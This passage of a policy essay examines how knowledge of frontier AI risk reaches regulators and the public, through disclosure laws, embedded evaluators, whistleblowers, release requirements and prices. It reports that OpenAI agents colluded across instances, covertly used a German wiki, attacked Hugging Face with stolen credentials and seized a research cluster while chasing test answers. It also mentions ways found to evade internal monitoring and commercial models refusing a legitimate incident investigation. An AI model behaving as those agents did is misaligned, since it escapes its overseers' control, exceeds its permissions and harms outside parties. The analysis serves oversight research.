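| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident | |

The wiki's moderator, the first outsider known to have noticed anything, saw unwanted posts on one website nine days after they began and had no particular reason to connect them with a frontier lab. After another 94 days, the public learned what the posts were.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) cites two people familiar with the matter who said company officials had known for weeks. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence that some staff knew in June. The researchers found that the agents had stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Both accounts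 could be true if technical staff stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it in August.

OpenAI did not give a date when it confirmed the incident. It called the incident an instance of misalignment like others it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting them. It promised to write one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The European Commission had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI by 7 September but, Nolan reports, would not say when it arrived. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that it had refused to answer.

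The researchers who exposed the incident had no inside access. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the internet for signs of other unauthorised agents and found more than 15,000 edits to the wiki. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Within hours of their report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing more sites that his own AI agent had found by searching for similar phrases and names. He belongs to a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

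Most of these finds were small, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. Even so, the episode is a good example of dispersed knowledge. Nobody directed the search, each volunteer tried different places, and their findings helped the original researchers add ten sites to their report. Fortune (2026) suggested that people would worry about the labs' oversight because outsiders had revealed the scale of the problem before the companies did. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not find out which company was running them.

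Hugging Face's part in the other incident is even more impressive, because it detected the intrusion, stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents on the company's own systems, but at first nothing connected this to Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they worked out what had happened by sharing it.

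OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The technical report published in August adds that the internal alert concerned separate activity and that the exchange with Hugging Face established the connection. Someone who read only the first announcement could easily have overestimated how much OpenAI had worked out alone.

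The attack also gave some support to Howard's case for openness. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse, and first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company makes its money from open models, made a broader case for openness in OpenAI's announcement, saying that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

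### Noticing an attack and foreseeing it

Hugging Face noticed the agents only after they had broken in. The first warnings were at OpenAI, where a team had seen agents behaving similarly about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's staff had further chances to recognize the problem on 27 June, when the people on call advised that the test need not stop, and on 5 July. The company later wrote that the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications. Hugging Face's staff had not seen any of these signs, so they could not have drawn the right conclusion from them.

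The wiki incident could have served as another warning. The Next Web points out that the agents involved had behaved much like those in the July attack, so OpenAI's investigators would have had a precedent if the company already knew about the incident. If OpenAI had made it public in June, Hugging Face's security team would have known that a lab's test could be a source of danger, though that might not have prevented the attack.

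Outsiders can also be badly wrong about what they have noticed. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, expected to find that a few agents had escaped. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that she was surprised to learn from the records that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating. Of these, 700 worked together on the attack. In less than a week, the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board that the investigators studied. Cotra had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but they had already found a general way to work them out. According to OpenAI, they continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they got the answers.

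A security team working for the victim could have established that many automated programs were attacking, but not that the programs had continued after finding the answers, or why. The difference matters for predicting what similar agents will do, because agents that stop once they have an answer are less dangerous than agents that go on to break into other systems in case the grader requires more. Cotra needed OpenAI's transcripts to find out which kind these were, and even her investigation focused mostly on one week and left out the earlier incidents in training.

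Outsiders did well in these cases partly because the agents left traces on other people's websites and servers, and partly because the damage could be repaired. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. No moderator or customer could have seen this, and OpenAI learned of it from an alert raised by its own monitoring. If agents had used such control to secretly tamper with the training of the next model, outsiders might have learned of it only from that model's behaviour.

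The evidence from 2026 therefore supports relying on outsiders to detect agents that escape onto the internet, provided the first escape is not itself the catastrophe. It gives much less support for relying on them to detect a loss of control that begins and stays inside a lab. Cotra thought the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, which she expected to start with agents taking over the AI company itself. Others who saw the same records may well disagree. But if a takeover did start that way, outsiders would have no chance to notice it until late.

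### How quickly the rest of the world catches up

Knowledge that only a few labs have today might be common next year. One way to estimate this delay is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use but not download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. That was eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

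The gap seems larger in computer security, which matters more for catastrophic risk than the average does. In October 2026 Epoch estimated it at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers sometimes train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, and that this raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores. If so, the public benchmarks overstate outsiders' access to frontier abilities.

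Labs publish some of their research, which is one of several ways know-how reaches other developers. For example, any company can now read how Anthropic reduced misbehaviour by training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and try the same. But labs tend to leave out the methods that would help a rival most, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

Lab staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including tacit knowledge such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An employee may still have to keep her old employer's specific secrets, so her new colleagues may benefit from her judgement without learning what she saw in its logs.

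Developers can also imitate a model without hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how the lab produced them. In April 2026 Epoch discussed distillation and hiring talented staff as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up with the frontier. A lab could block distillation by keeping its best models for internal use, which is one argument for requiring labs to release them. Howard mentioned theft, bribery and blackmail as further possibilities, since a model is a file of numbers that anyone can copy once they have it.

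None of these routes gives outsiders everything they would need. A researcher with an open-weight model can study it more thoroughly than any customer can study a closed one, and may find weaknesses that most models share. She can also learn roughly what a closed model of similar ability could do. But the closed model was trained differently, so it may have faults that hers lacks. Even if GLM-5.3 were as good at hacking as last spring's closed models, studying it would not reveal what those models had done on their developers' computers.

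### Whether a lag of months matters

The published estimates mostly compare open models with publicly available closed ones, so they leave out the time labs spend using a model internally. If a lab's staff use a new model for six months before release, and open-weight developers take another four months to match it, outsiders would be able to study the inner workings of a comparable model ten months after the staff began using theirs. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, those ten months would contain as much progress as 20 months used to.

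Events at OpenAI in 2026 moved faster than even the shortest estimate of this lag, about three months. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and agents took control of the company's research cluster 68 days later, on 19 July. The models mainly responsible were for internal use only, so the public could not study them during that time. Outsiders could have studied earlier models, and some had warned about agents cheating on tests, but Cotra's surprise suggests that even well-informed people were unprepared for the scale of what happened.

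If dangers develop over years instead, a lag of months matters much less, because outsiders could study each generation of models and pass on what they learned well before its worst effects arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to this, because they think AI will change society only as fast as organisations learn to use it. Past technologies did spread slowly, but a lab can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. The slow spread of AI products is therefore weak evidence about how fast a loss of control inside a lab would unfold.

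The lag can help prevent misuse because it gives defenders a head start. When open-weight models catch up, attackers get the new abilities too, and Semafor notes that users can remove the models' guardrails. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview in early April, so a lag of six to seven months would have given them until about October or November before attackers could download a model equally good at finding flaws. That is a reasonable amount of time to fix a lot of software, but maintainers can start only when someone with access to the model tells them what flaws it has found.

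## Ways of getting the knowledge out of the labs

Governments, like those software maintainers, have to wait for someone with access to a frontier model to tell them what it does. The second premise of the argument against steering is that no central authority can gather the knowledge it needs in time and without losing what matters in it. Hayek's planner had to gather knowledge from millions of shippers and foremen, whereas there are only a handful of frontier labs. Much of what the labs know is already in files, but they decide who can read them.

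The knowledge can get out in five main ways, which differ in what they convey and how soon:

| Channel | What it conveys | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Short accounts of incidents and of the risks of internal use | State or EU authorities | Hours to 15 days after an incident, otherwise every quarter |
| Embedded evaluators | How the lab trains its models, what they can do, how they misbehave, and some of the staff's judgement | A few people inside the lab, then readers of their reports | Days for the evaluators, weeks or months for everyone else |
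| Employees who speak out | Whatever the employee happens to know | A regulator, a manager or a reporter | Unpredictably |
| Public release | What the model can do and how it behaves in ordinary use | Everyone | From the day of release |
| Open evidence and open research | Test results, records of misbehaviour and, at the extreme, training methods | Everyone, including rival labs | On publication, or as the work happens |

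### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these laws and the European Union's AI Act, as they stood in January 2026, treat models that a company uses only internally. It also covers the code of practice that spells out how companies can comply with the EU act.

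The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use evades the company's oversight. Every quarter, developers must also send the authorities a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use. After a critical safety incident, they have 15 days to file a report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Europe, companies that sign the code agree to report serious incidents even if the model involved never reaches the market.

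The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could have mattered in 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI had treated what they found as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on 30 June, nine days before the agents began to attack Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the attack was nearly over. But a lab has to recognise an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI's responders thought the test could continue.

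Both states ask only for summaries in the quarterly reports, so officials don't get the test results or the logs behind them and can't independently check what the company writes. A summary of Anthropic's February survey, for example, could have left out the answers that staff later changed and still contained nothing false.

Summaries also go out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do far more, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to tell anyone until the next summary was due. Both laws also call for a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A model might start as one team's experiment and end up writing most of the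 company's code without anyone deciding to use it extensively.

European regulators get a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, they mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The AI Act may require the detailed report for some of these internal models too, because a company that builds a model into a system and puts the system into service for its own use may count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in serious internal use, though the boundaries are untested.

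### Asking about a model nobody has heard of

A regulator normally first establishes that the law applies to a company's activity, then demands documents, decides whether the company has complied, and penalises it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment breaks this sequence at the first step. Whether the law applies to a model may depend on how much compute went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. Only the company knows these things, and the regulator can't demand them until she has shown that the law applies. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors supply much of this information unprompted when a company sells a model, but not when the company only uses it internally.

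The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters), but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also stop companies from releasing models that do not comply. That would not deter a company that never releases its models, and such a company could break the law for years before anyone found out.

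New York's law requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials then know which companies to question, but not which models those companies have.

Frontier AI companies are easy to find. Most of the labs are well known, and nobody can hide data centres that cost billions of dollars. Officials are much less likely to guess that a particular unreleased model exists, such as Anthropic's Model 2. But a legislature could require labs to notify regulators of every model above a certain size as soon as they finish training it. Cities similarly require builders to apply for permits, so that inspectors don't have to find each building site themselves. The circularity is therefore a flaw in how these laws are drafted, and legislators could remove most of it.

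A rule would still need a threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest counting the total compute a company spends running a model. This would be harder to game than a rule about "extensive" use, but it could cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. It would also be hard to detect a lab that kept quiet, and Kwon and Casper conclude that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

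Regulators in some other industries get information while work is under way or before it starts. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies have to submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a similar arrangement for AI in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier lab to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the lab with access close to that of an employee. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and asked governments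 to require it of them. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. By the time outsiders see the final version, a lab may have been using the model for months, long enough for it to have interfered with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the lab monitors its models, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. The model may also realise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in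 development.

Outside researchers can learn a lot from even a short stay at a lab. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

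Anthropic put its commitment into practice on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has also taken on SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and begun discussions with Hugging Face.

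Only a short time earlier, METR had much less information to work with. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

Embedding evaluators in a lab can also convey some tacit knowledge. An evaluator who spends months next to a lab's researchers will notice things that no quarterly summary would contain, such as which test results worry them and which they dismiss, and she can ask why.

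OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organisations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

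Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but broke a promise about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but each of these teams gets access only to what its project needs. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a different and weaker pledge in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

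EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

Bank supervisors have more power than METR but tell the public less. They work for the state, have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can't order the company to do anything. But supervisors normally keep their reports on individual banks confidential, whereas METR publishes its assessments.

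Access and power together may still not be enough. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, it concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedding evaluators in a lab may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

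METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than an ordinary auditor is. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies. Critics still worry about conflicts of interest, citing the auditing industry's record, and want stronger government regulation.

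METR still depends on companies for future access, and it wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that the need for good relations had influenced how it handled the process, including which redactions it objected to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These were small concessions, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a regulator would want comparisons between companies, and a bank supervisor's access does not depend on the bank's goodwill.

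### What an evaluator may publish

Under Anthropic's October terms, the company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how it designs its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report). METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

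These terms do not seem to have applied to the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research that METR published three weeks later, perhaps because that project had begun in August. We can therefore learn little from it about how the narrower categories will work, though "details of how it designs its models" could cover a lot if a company's lawyers interpret it broadly.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is stricter in one important respect. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

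Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that a monitoring tool has seemed unreliable since its last update. If the team finds in the logs that the tool is missing things, it can publish that. If the engineer is relying on experience and a few odd cases, the team needs OpenAI's signed approval to publish the remark. The rule makes some sense, because lunchtime remarks are often wrong and people may talk more freely if nobody can quote them. But it filters out insiders' judgement, which is the part of a lab's knowledge that is hardest to get any other way.

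Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to attest to something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal. This right doesn't give the public the missing facts, but it prevents a lab from citing the evaluators' presence as proof of safety when they were unable to reach a conclusion.

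### Employees who speak out

An employee may be the first to notice that a lab's official account leaves something out, and she can speak up the same day. State laws protect employees unevenly. As Kwon and Casper explain, California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them every month on the investigation. New York's law has no equivalent. Even in California, an engineer who works on training and discovers something alarming may lack this protection.

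California's SB 53 protects employees who share information with the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators.

That omission looks more serious since OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

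The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had cited the manner of communicating with METR as the problem, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because the messages, the policies and the findings of the investigation are all inside OpenAI. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a reasonable confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something she needed to know. Labs need such rules, if only to keep the weak points of their bioweapon filters secret.

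The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on the answer. A researcher who is unsure which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations whose work partly depends on such conversations. Anthropic's instruction to its staff to treat evaluators like colleagues is easy to give and removes much of this doubt.

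Even employees who don't fear dismissal usually know only part of what is happening. Someone on the security team may see a strange alert without knowing how the lab trained the model that caused it. Even OpenAI's leaders misjudged what they saw in July. An employee who talks to a reporter without documents can convey alarm but not much evidence, as with Axios's anonymous sources in November. Taking documents would put her at greater risk.

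### Releasing the model

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the public to be able to examine the models directly. Amodei had suggested, in a second essay about pacing AI development, that a lab should have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require a model to have been in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.

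This proposal is the closest to Hayek's own solution, because it takes information to the people who hold local knowledge. The hospital, the software maintainer and the volunteer searching old wikis could try the model in circumstances that no lab would think of. They would learn what it can do and how it behaves in ordinary use, but not how the lab trained it or what it had done on the lab's computers.

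Patel expects labs to release less unless they are forced to release more. As progress speeds up, a three-month lead over public models will mean a larger lead in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does not help a lab build the next one, such as designing safeguards and interfaces, consulting lawyers, and teaching the model to make slides. If each release seems to threaten more jobs, a lab may keep its models private to avoid the political reaction. It also stands to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling today's models for a little longer.

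The obvious objection is that the models could be misused. Some of the people who spoke to Axios thought the best internal models were already too dangerous to release. A determined user might get one to help with a biological weapon, and the systems meant to catch this might fail.

Patel replies that a lab with such weak safeguards has even less justification for letting the model develop its successor. He compares such a lab to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and so leaves it at home with the baby. He argues that if the lab's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He accepts that labs should take time to build safeguards before a release. He would even let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't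 use it to speed up their own work.

This is a good answer to a lab that doubts whether it can control its model, but a weaker one to a lab worried about misuse. Patel claims that the problems a lab must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before the model builds its successor. But a model that always does exactly what its user wants would be fairly safe with a careful researcher and very dangerous with a terrorist. A lab could honestly say that such a model was fit for its own staff but not for the public.

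If the public version refuses to do AI research, people outside the lab cannot learn how good it is at AI research, which is the ability that makes the waiting period necessary. Kwon and Casper note that labs also use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Ninety days of public use would reveal little about how those models behave. Embedded evaluators could test the internal version during the same 90 days.

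### Publishing the evidence

Evaluators can also fail to pass on what they learn if they publish only their conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Most of what the companies say about this risk is too vague to verify or disprove. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark just because the lab trained it to.

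She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own judgements on difficult questions instead of relying on METR's.

Publication would also benefit the labs. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details in private, so each lab learns about the others' safety work mainly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rival companies' reports for practical ideas and find too little detail to copy. Publication would also let scientists outside the labs contribute. A loss of control over AI would harm them like anyone else, but they have much less to gain from faster development, so they might weigh safety against speed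 differently. People could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator and publish a flattering verdict.

Public evidence can help with Hayek's problem of selecting the experts. Other experts can criticise an evaluator's reasoning, and a minister who knows little about AI can at least see whether the experts agree.

METR came close to this standard in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret those events about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research fell far short of the standard, probably because an account of how a lab improves its models would be more useful to competitors.

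### Opening all the research

A much more radical version is part of *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. Each would let the other see all its AI research, and they would discuss and perhaps ban whatever seemed too dangerous. Everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, such as training code or model designs, and could run any experiment that a researcher could run. Model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret.

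Cotra's experience with the *Frontier Risk Report* explains why this appeals to her. METR sent the four companies a questionnaire in which every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model's design let it think in something other than English, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Like Hayek's planner, it therefore had little chance of discovering a danger it had not already thought of.

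Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more people, considerations came up that it had not thought of.

If research were open, outsiders could investigate anything that looked odd. Rules would be easier to enforce, since researchers at competing labs could see what a company was doing and complain. It would also be much harder for a company to sell a government a model trained to be secretly loyal to the company. But Cotra thinks open research would be very hard to achieve, because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors.

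Open research would also spread dangerous know-how. If a lab discovered how to make models much better at finding software flaws, criminals and governments outside the agreement could read the method too. Keeping the weights secret would not stop anyone with enough computers from using the method to train their own model. Open-weight developers are only months behind even without the leading labs' code. With it, they would presumably be closer, and software maintainers would lose part of their head start over attackers.

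A supporter could answer that a training method has little use without the computers to run it, and that the same agreement would control who may train a frontier model. This is fair as long as the agreement holds and training stays expensive. If either condition failed, nobody could make the methods secret again.

Much of the benefit does not require going that far. People can learn from test results and records of misbehaviour how dangerous a model is without learning how to build one. Some records are exceptions, such as a log that shows step by step how an agent broke into a company, but an evaluator can describe such a log without publishing it.

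### Inherent losses and chosen ones

Some knowledge about frontier AI risk stays inside the labs because of rules that companies and legislators chose, rather than because of the nature of the knowledge. Anthropic could veto METR's review of its August report, but gave up the veto for later work. A lab has 15 days to report an incident in California and three in New York. OpenAI requires an attestation for what employees say, and state laws require summaries when they could require data. There are sometimes respectable reasons for such rules, since a lab that had to publish every discovery would have less reason to pay for research. But a government that wanted more of the knowledge could get it by changing the rules.

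Other losses would persist under any terms. Embedded evaluators can acquire some of the researchers' tacit judgement, but they can't put all of it in a report, so readers will always have to trust them to some extent. An inspector who watched every log live would still learn about a rare behaviour only when it happened, just as the lab would. Expertise is also scarce. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

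Disclosure can also change what people write down. Engineers who know that a regulator will read their incident log may describe incidents more cautiously, or talk about them instead of recording them. This happens in any organisation that faces lawsuits, and no law can completely prevent it. An evaluator who works in the building has a better chance of hearing what engineers leave out of the log.

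A few facts are dangerous in themselves, such as the questions that get past a bioweapon filter. A lab cannot safely publish these, but it could give them to a small government office with vetted staff and secure computers. This is almost the reverse of Hayek's problem, because a central authority could receive the knowledge more easily and safely than the public could.

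## Whether prices can carry knowledge of catastrophic risk

Someone who trusts markets could answer that no authority needs to receive the labs' knowledge if prices convey enough of it. The argument against steering relies on prices to link the people who each hold part of the knowledge. Hayek's can-maker never learns why tin has become scarce, but uses less of it because it costs more. If frontier AI worked the same way, a lab whose models had become more dangerous would pay more for insurance and capital, and would therefore become more careful without anyone ordering it to.

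### What makes the price of tin informative

Hayek did not list the conditions that a price must meet to do this, but his example meets at least five:

| Condition | Tin | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People trade it often | Dealers buy and sell tin every working day | Nobody trades the risk itself; shares in a lab are the nearest thing |
| People who know something can trade on it | A merchant who hears of a flooded mine buys tin | Lab staff know the most and may not trade on it |
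| Whoever causes a cost pays it | The can-maker pays for each tonne she uses | Most of the damage would fall on people outside the company |
| Mistakes soon cost money | A dealer who guesses wrong loses within weeks | A lab or insurer can be wrong for decades before it loses anything |
| The number alone is enough to act on | Nobody needs to know why tin is scarce | The right precaution depends on the cause |

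Hayek thought the tin trade acts as one market because people's limited fields of vision overlap. The miner deals with the smelter, the smelter with the merchant and the merchant with the can-maker, so information passes along the chain. A lab's safety team has no such chain of trading partners. Its members mostly talk to each other, and they have signed confidentiality agreements.

The cause matters because different catastrophes require different precautions. Suppose a hospital learned from a price only that the chance of an AI catastrophe had doubled. It should update its old scanners if the danger is a wave of cyberattacks and buy masks if the danger is an engineered virus, but it can do nothing if the danger is a loss of control inside a lab. The price would be more useful to the lab, which could look for the cause itself.

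Slow correction may be the hardest problem to fix. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a careless insurer charges as if it were 0.1 per cent. The insurer has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it would take customers from a rival that charged the correct premium. Insurers with better judgement would therefore usually lose to careless ones, unlike in the tin market, where dealers with poor judgement usually lose money to better judges.

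### An illustration: a $1 trillion firm and a $10 trillion disaster

To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the firm can lose at most its own value, so its owners face an expected loss of 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Other people bear the remaining $90 billion.

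If the project would earn $30 billion, the owners come out $20 billion ahead, while the world as a whole is $70 billion worse off. The firm would also have too little reason to take precautions. A safety measure that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected damage but save the owners only $5 billion. In general, a firm worth W that might cause a larger damage D bears only W/D of the expected damage.

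A firm of this size is realistic. Anthropic's recent share sales implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Because of the same limit, an investor watching the share price could easily miss a doubling of the risk. If the chance of the disaster rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the firm in the example would lose only about another 1 per cent of its value. Ordinary news moves prices much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent in October on news of slower revenue growth.

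Owners and managers care about more than the value of their shares. They would suffer in a disaster like everyone else, and many people at the labs sincerely fear one. Those motives may restrain a lab, but they don't depend on prices.

### When nobody is left to collect

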